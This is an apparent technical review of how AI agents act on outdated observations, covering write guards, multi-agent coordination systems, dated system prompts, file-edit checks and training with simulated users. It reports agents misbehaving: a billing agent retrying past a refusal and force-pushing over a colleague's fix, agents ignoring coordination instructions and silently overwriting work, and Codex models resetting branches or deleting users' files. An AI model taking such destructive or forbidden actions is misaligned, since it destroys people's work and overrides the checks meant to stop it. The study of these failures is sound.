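The researchers compared several guards. A global guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed, and a version guard blocks it if the record has changed. A predicate guard checks the facts that make the action safe, regardless of the record's version. For the snapshot, it replaces the last line of the statement with conditions such as `validation = 'PASSED'` and `promoted = FALSE`.

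The main test used a PostgreSQL database, where a second process made its change between the check and the write. The test ran each method on 3,520 scripted decisions.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
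| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

With the change forced into the gap, checking first was no better than not checking at all. The 45.5% follows from the design, because five of the eleven scripted conditions contained a harmful change and every one of those got through. The 80% similarly seems to reflect that four of the five harmless conditions raised the version number. In real use, both figures would depend on what other people do to the data. (The last column can exceed 54.5% because it counts a correct final state even if the other process produced it.)

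Checking first looked much better when the other processes made changes at random times. With sixteen processes each making 20 changes a second, and the agent pausing for 0.3 seconds before writing, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe. With a separate check just before the write, at most about 0.2% were unsafe in any configuration. The version and predicate guards let no unsafe writes through.

The formula predicts a similar result. A change arrived during the pause in 74% of the unchecked attempts, which implies about 4.5 changes per second to each record. At that rate, the chance of a change during the check and write, which together typically took about 0.2 milliseconds, is about 0.1%. A last-moment check by software is therefore nearly as good as a conditional write against random changes, but it is useless against a change that someone times to fall between the check and the write. If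 the model had to read the result of the check before writing, that gap would last seconds, and another change would be almost certain at this rate.

### Who supplies the version number

A version guard needs the number of the version the agent read. The agent can include this number in its request, or the harness can record it when the agent reads the data. To compare the two, the researchers replayed 3,456 proposed actions from three small models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) against the database. When the guard used the number the model had written, 4.9% of the decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the number the harness had recorded.

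The difference came from models miscopying the version number. Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to an unsafe write. If it reads version 17 but writes 18, and a failed validation then raises the record to 18, the numbers match and the write goes through. The Qwen and Gemma models copied accurately and had unsafe write rates of at most 1.1%. Larger models probably copy even more accurately, but the harness already has the right number, so there is little reason to have the model supply it.

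The models' stated confidence was nearly the highest possible for most proposals, and it was about as good as chance at separating safe writes from unsafe ones. The same was true of two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. A model that hasn't seen the change has no information that would make it doubt its proposal.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The predicate guard's perfect record holds only for the dangers it was designed to catch. The researchers held back five others, including deleting a file that a new job now refers to, granting a role after the approval has expired, and adding workers to a job when the shared quota has run out. The guard let all five through in every trial.

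The version guard caught the three that changed the record itself, although nobody had specified them in advance. It missed the new reference and the exhausted quota because those changes were in other tables and didn't change the record's version. The version guard also refuses many actions because of harmless changes, while the predicate guard misses harmful changes that nobody listed. A system could use the version guard for irreversible actions, where a needless refusal does much less harm than a mistaken action, and the predicate guard elsewhere.

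Adding the missing condition to the predicate didn't fully fix the deletion case. The extended guard stopped the deletion if the new reference already existed, but when another process was adding the reference at the same moment, every deletion still went through. The unsafe rate fell to zero only when both processes had to lock the same record first. Locking added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion, but it requires control over every program that can add a reference.

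Permissions that another system manages cause the same problem, because a database can't make a write conditional on a fact it doesn't store. When the harness checked the agent's authorization in a separate table and then wrote, the write was unsafe in the 9.1% of trials in which someone withdrew the authorization between the two steps.

### After a refusal

A refusal protects the data only while the agent accepts it, and the billing agent did not. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested how the explanation for a refusal affects the next step, using 1,839 refusals from four small models. In all of these cases, no retry could be safe.

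| What the agent received with the refusal | Tried the unsafe write again |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated reading | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current state | 26.6% |
| "A required condition failed", with the current state | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

Showing the current state alone roughly halved the retries, and describing the refusal as a failed condition removed most of the rest. Naming the condition made a further difference of less than five percentage points, the threshold the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share fell from 96.5% to 4.6% between the first and last rows. These models apparently treat a message that only reports a version conflict as a technical fault and try again with the new number.

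The retry rates probably overstate the problem for current commercial agents, since the four models have at most eight billion parameters and couldn't reason before answering. The guard results depend less on the model, but they come from scripted changes to a single local database. The researchers also developed both the guards and the scoring program for the same tasks.

### Several agents on the same files

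When many agents work on one project, each agent's changes make the others' observations go out of date faster. Developers often avoid this problem by giving each agent its own copy of the code and merging the copies at the end. By then, the agents may have built on incompatible assumptions. For example, one agent may have written calls to a function whose parameters another has changed. The merge then succeeds, but the program breaks.

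Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, keep all the agents in one shared workspace and make every edit conditional. Their system, STORM, records each file $g$ that an agent has read in a list $S$, together with its version at the time. It accepts an edit only if

$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every } g \in S$$

The check also covers files the agent has only read. If an agent edits `orders.py` based on a function it read in `prices.py`, the edit is rejected when either file has changed since the agent read it. The agent then receives the current text of the file it wanted to edit, the differences since its last reading, and a list of the other files that have changed. It also gets a short reservation on the file it wanted to edit, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

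The researchers tested STORM on sixteen Python projects from Commit0, an existing benchmark of real projects with the code inside their functions removed. A manager agent divided the work of rewriting the missing code among up to four other agents. The table shows the average share of each project's tests that passed.

| Model | One agent | Separate copies, merged later | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
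| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies with all three models but beat a single agent only with Sonnet. It led with every model when the researchers counted all tests together, which gives large projects more weight. STORM also has agents leave comments about the purpose of their edits, so its results can't be attributed to the write check alone. When the researchers relied on instructions to keep agents from interfering with each other, Sonnet scored 65.4%, because the agents often ignored the instructions and silently overwrote each other's work.

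STORM's version guard covers everything an agent has read, which is often a lot. An agent that searches a whole project before starting could have its edit rejected because a comment changed in a file it only skimmed. When the researchers increased the number of agents from four to eight, the share of reviewed edits that passed fell from 81% to 67%, although the final code still improved.

### Why locks and retries suit agents badly

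The traditional alternative is to lock a file so that nobody else can change it until the agent has finished. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried this with twenty agents. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, so that all twenty worked only as fast as two or three. Some changed the shared file without taking the lock at all. Cursor then tried conditional writes, which were simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes instead. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy among the agents, and Cursor then divided them into planners and workers. In a later account, Cursor says that dropping the locks reduced the overhead but not the agents' confusion.

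This comes from a difference in speed. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more work on concurrency in groups of agents, points out that a database transaction takes microseconds while a model's inference takes seconds to minutes. A lock held for minutes blocks all the other agents. Optimistic control avoids this, but each conflict wastes minutes of inference.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both costs on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict. In one pair, agent A repairs three services that are running a faulty software version, while agent B sets up a trial copy of one of them, using whatever version that service is running. B checks the version just before A repairs the service, and A listed the services to repair before B's copy existed. Both agents report success, but the copy runs the faulty version.

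The two agents never wrote to the same object, so assigning them separate files would not have prevented this. A conditional write that checked only the object being written would not have prevented it either, because the trial copy was new and the outdated fact was in something B had read.

| Method | Time | Trial copy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty |
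| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

With locks, the agents deadlocked, each waiting for something the other had locked, and B had to start again. Under abort and retry, B finished its work, failed validation because A had changed what B had read, and repeated everything. Over all ten pairs, locks produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial and made the work only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents in turn. Abort and retry was slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

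CoAgent relies on the model to decide whether a change matters. It ranks the agents at the start. When an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has read, CoAgent sends the lower-ranked agent a notice with the new value. In the example, B received the repaired version number, recognised that only one setting of its trial copy depended on it, and corrected that setting. Notices go only to lower-ranked agents, because two agents that kept notifying each other could go on revising forever.

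Across the ten pairs, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In five of 100 trials, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. That error rate is low compared with the experiments in which files changed after agents had read them and the agents gave wrong answers even after seeing the new text. But these were short tasks with two agents each. CoAgent also detects only changes made through its own tools, so no agent gets a notice if a colleague edits a file directly.

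Retrying becomes more attractive if it doesn't discard the model's reasoning. *TomasuLLM*, by Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), predicts an agent's next tool calls and runs them early in isolated copies of the workspace. It uses a result only if the agent then requests that call and every file the call read is still at the same version. Otherwise it discards the result and runs the call normally, which takes machine time but no inference by the main model. This made coding agents about 1.3 times as fast, and an audit of 4,010 such decisions found no wrongly accepted results.

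Both systems treat irreversible actions separately. CoAgent normally lets an agent write at once because the tool comes with a way to undo its effect, such as restoring a saved copy of a deleted database. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, it makes the agent wait until all higher-ranked agents have finished. TomasuLLM never runs such actions early. Both approaches slow the agent down on the actions for which an outdated reading would do the most harm.

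## What developers give and teach their agents

STORM and CoAgent are research systems. The documents developers publish about their own agents describe simpler measures: a date in the system prompt, instructions about recent events, a check in the file-editing tool, and training not to undo a user's work.

### Dates and cutoffs in system prompts

Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its Claude chat apps. The 9 November version of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and has a placeholder for the current date and time. Anthropic instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. If a user asks about something that may have changed, such as who holds an office, the model should give the latest answer it knows, mention that it may be outdated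 and suggest a web search.

In its prompt, Anthropic also instructs Opus 5 to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its knowledge cutoff that it can't check. Under that rule, Gemini 3 should have told Karpathy that it couldn't verify his news articles instead of calling them fakes. The prompt doesn't show how often Opus 5 follows the rule.

Anthropic also adds individual facts by hand. Besides the notice about export controls, the prompt contains a list of current models. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in that list between the 30 October and 9 November versions. Another line gives a helpline for people with eating disorders, because an older one no longer operates. Such corrections cover only changes that somebody at the company noticed and thought important enough to include. They can also go out of date. The November version still describes a system for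 redirecting some questions as "very recent", although it was introduced with Claude Fable 5 in June.

Some corrections concern events from before the cutoff. According to Willison, the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. The reliable cutoff of Opus 4.6 was May 2025, four months after the inauguration. If Willison's explanation is right, developers may have to remind a model of even a major event from the last months before its cutoff. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

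Most of these instructions apply only when the model recognises that its knowledge may be outdated, and models are poor at recognising this. Anthropic's rule about children's medicine avoids the problem because the subject of the question triggers the check, whether or not the model has any doubt. If a user says that a medicine is for a child, the model should search for the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should not give a dose from memory. Anthropic's reason is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler, and the earlier calculation also supports checking when an error could do serious harm. A company could similarly require a coding agent to look up the current release before adding any library.

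The published prompts cover only some uses of the models. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search. Willison points out that it doesn't publish the descriptions of the model's tools either, and *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) adds that the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork are also unpublished. If Anthropic tells its models to put the current year in search queries, the instruction is therefore probably in text it doesn't publish.

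Updates to these prompts also don't apply to the API that other companies use to build their own agents. Those companies have to supply the date, the cutoff and any recent facts themselves, which the company in the billing example had not done.

### A date that stays the same

According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt gives Claude the current date "at the start of every conversation". This is enough for a short chat but works less well for a long session.

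Suppose, for illustration, that sessions are equally likely to start at any time of day. After $s$ hours, the chance that midnight has passed is $s/24$, up to a full day. Averaged over a session of $h$ hours, the share of the time in which the agent has the wrong date is

$$\frac{1}{h}\int_0^h \frac{s}{24}\,ds = \frac{h}{48} \qquad (h \le 24)$$

The date would be wrong about 6% of the time in a three-hour session, 50% in a day-long session, and 80% in a 60-hour run, like the longest in AgentTime. Short tasks probably cross midnight less often than these figures imply, since people mostly start them during the day, but conversations that people resume days later always do.

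A date that is wrong by one day rarely matters in a changelog, but it matters a lot if a user asks an agent to book a table for tomorrow. The date can be wrong from the start, for example if the harness takes it from a server set to UTC. When a user in Los Angeles writes at 17:00 on 9 November, the agent already has 10 November in its context.

Bui's open-source coding agent, OpenDev, assembles its system prompt when the program creates the agent and again when the set of available tools changes (*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, 2026). A date in such a prompt would stay the same until the prompt was assembled again.

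OpenDev also has a feature that could solve this. The harness inserts short reminders into the conversation when certain events occur, because models follow their initial instructions less reliably as a session gets longer. A harness could insert a new date in the same way after midnight or when a user returns. This takes less computation than correcting the original line, because providers can usually reuse earlier computation only up to the first change in the context. A fresh date would fix the changelog and the booking, but probably not the agent's decisions about when to look again, since a timestamp on every message improved those decisions only slightly in TicToc.

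### Checks in file-editing tools

A current date gives an agent no information about whether a colleague has edited a file, but the tool that makes the agent's edit can find out. Roman and Roman (2026), in *Orchestral AI*, describe such a check in Orchestral, a framework for building agents in Python. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a file, the harness records this and keeps a hash of the content.
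2. When the agent requests an edit, the tool looks for that record. If there is none, it refuses the edit with the error "File Not Read".
3. If there is a record, the tool computes the file's hash again and compares it with the recorded one.
4. If the two match, the tool makes the edit. If they differ, it returns the error "File Modified Since Read", with the times of the last reading and of the change, and an instruction to read the file again before retrying.

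In Roman and Roman's example, an agent read a file at 14:27, someone changed it at 15:35, and the agent then tried to edit it.

A tool could compare modification times instead of hashes, which saves reading the whole file. But a modification time changes when someone saves a file without altering it, and some programs reset it. A hash depends only on the content, so if a colleague makes a change and then undoes it, the hashes match and the tool correctly allows the agent's edit.

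Orchestral's tool also requires the agent to copy the exact text that it wants to replace, so the edit fails if that passage no longer exists. The hash protects against changes elsewhere in the file. If a colleague adds a required parameter to a function at the top, a passage at the bottom stays the same, but new code there that calls the function in the old way will fail. The hash also makes the tool refuse some edits needlessly, for example after an automatic formatter has only changed the spacing. If the file is local, the agent then only has to read it once more.

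The design fits the results of the tests on conditional writes. The harness records the hash, so the model can't miscopy it the way models miscopied version numbers. The error message explains the refusal and gives the next step. Roman and Roman don't measure how often the check prevents an overwrite or how agents react to the message.

Bui's OpenDev has a rule in its system prompt to read a file before editing it, and its tools separately detect when the model's reading of a file is out of date. If the model ignores the rule, the tools can still catch the mistake. This seems a sensible precaution, since STORM found that agents often ignored instructions to avoid interfering with each other's work.

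### What the file checks miss

A record that the agent read a file doesn't mean that the text is still in its context. Orchestral can cut a tool's output to a fixed length, such as 5,000 characters, or have a cheaper model summarise it. OpenDev shortens older observations as the context fills up. If nobody has changed the file, the hashes still match, so the agent can edit it with only a fragment or a summary in context. Requiring the agent to copy the text it is replacing helps, because it then needs the exact wording of at least that passage.

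The check also covers only the file that the agent is editing. Unlike STORM, it would accept an edit to `orders.py` that relies on an outdated reading of `prices.py`. It would not protect the web-shop agent, which answered a question without editing the configuration file.

Most coding agents can also change files by running commands. Without using the editing tool, a single command can replace text in a hundred files, restore an old version from Git or run a Python script that rewrites a folder. Orchestral offers agents both a command line and a Python tool. It can block commands that match dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and its contents, or ask the user for approval, but neither measure compares the current files with what the agent has read. Its tool for writing whole files makes automatic backups, which help a user recover from an overwrite but don't prevent it.

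Features that change the conversation can also create outdated readings. Orchestral lets users remove their last message and everything after it. Roman and Roman describe this as an operation on the conversation, so any files the agent edited in the removed part presumably stay edited. The agent then continues from a context that describes an earlier state of the project. The hash check should detect the change if the harness has kept the hash from the earlier reading.

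Local file checks can't protect a remote branch or an online service. When the billing agent forced its push, its files could all have matched their recorded hashes, because the colleague's fix existed only on the server. Git's conditional forced push, `--force-with-lease`, would have saved the fix, because it overwrites the remote branch only if the branch is still in the state that the local copy last recorded. But if a program on the agent's machine fetches the branch in the background, that record changes, and the push goes through even though the agent never looked at the new changes.

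According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), its coding agent Codex has no network access by default and can edit files only in the user's current workspace. Without a network connection, the agent can't overwrite a remote branch, but it also can't look up the newest version of a library. Users can turn on access to particular sites, and OpenAI mentions installing or updating libraries as one reason to do so. The restrictions don't protect files inside the workspace, which the user may also be editing.

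### Why training on frozen copies doesn't reward looking again

An agent that rechecks its observations when no tool forces it to must have learned to do so. Developers teach coding agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes using this method to train codex-1, the model behind the first version of Codex, to run tests repeatedly until they passed.

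A convenient training task starts from a saved copy of a project and ends with tests of the agent's work. If only the agent changes the files in between, reading a file again can return only what the agent has already read or written. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the agent reads again before acting, $c$ the cost of doing so, $q$ the share of tasks in which someone else changes the file, and $L$ the reward that the agent loses by missing such a change. If $J_0$ is the expected reward without any changes or extra readings, the expected reward is

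$$J(\rho) = J_0 - \rho c - (1-\rho)\,qL, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\rho} = qL - c$$

On frozen copies, $q = 0$ and the slope is $-c$, so training slightly discourages rereading, or has no effect on it if readings carry no penalty. If each reading reduces the reward by 0.5% and missing a change reduces it to zero, rereading raises the expected reward once more than one task in 200 contains a change. In practice, training would probably need many more such tasks, because such a rare event produces a very weak signal. Agents trained on frozen copies still reread sometimes, since they have to check their own edits.

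Training on frozen copies may also teach an agent the wrong explanation for a change. If nobody else edits the files during training, an unfamiliar line must come from the agent's own earlier work, so the agent can safely remove it. The billing agent made this assumption when Git rejected its push.

The way people used the first Codex resembled such a training task. Each agent worked in its own cloud container with a copy of the user's code. If the user kept editing the original, the agent's copy stayed the same, and conflicts appeared only when the user combined the two. But when an agent runs on the user's own computer, the user and the agent can edit the same files at the same time.

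### Training with a simulated user

Developers can train agents in environments that change. In research on small models, TicToc's training improved decisions about whether to call a tool again, and STT-Arena's training taught a model to recheck the state after a failure. OpenAI has described similar training for a commercial product.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across the user's edits during a task. OpenAI's examples include force-pushing, resetting a Git branch and deleting files that Git doesn't track. A user's unfinished edits are especially vulnerable to the last two, because Git may never have stored a copy.

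To counter this, OpenAI added a "user model" to the reinforcement learning, a simulated user that made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions, and it used the same training for the next two Codex models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds that the Codex command-line tool now also includes instructions for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The table shows the test scores, where 1 is perfect. The last score comes from thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

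| Model | Score | Measures that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Simulated user in training |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Simulated user in training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Simulated user in training, new instructions in the command-line tool |

The scores are only weak evidence that the training works. They rose by 0.04 from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex, though OpenAI doesn't describe this training for GPT-5.1-Codex, and by 0.05 when OpenAI introduced the simulated user. OpenAI doesn't compare the same model with and without the training, so the second increase may come partly from other improvements. The largest gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which cut failures from 24% to 12%, but that model had new instructions as well as new training. The test also combines preserving a user's edits with avoiding destructive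 actions in general, so its score doesn't measure how often a model undid someone's work.

OpenAI observed the problem after a model had come across the user's edit, and the reward mainly teaches a better response to such edits. It encourages agents to notice edits in one situation, because an agent that replaces a whole file without rereading it may erase the user's edit and lose the reward. But if the user changes a setting that the agent has read but doesn't edit, the agent can keep using the old value and still receive the reward. If the user renames a function, the agent can also leave the new name in place but call the function by its old name in new code, though it may then fail the task's own tests.

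The reward, as OpenAI describes it, also doesn't depend on whether the user's edit is right. SWE-Touch tests the case where the edit is wrong and the agent should correct it. The instruction to ask the user is a reasonable answer if the user is there to reply. An agent working overnight would have to wait until morning or continue with other parts of the task.

OpenAI has continued to examine this problem in its general models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) both have sections on accidental data-destructive actions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also reran the test of whether a model preserves a user's changes.

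The same kind of training could cover changes that a file check can't detect. A simulated colleague could push a fix to a shared branch after the agent has read it, or change a setting in an online service. The reward could then depend on whether the final state is right for everyone. That would teach an agent to check a remote system again before acting on it and to leave other people's edits alone.
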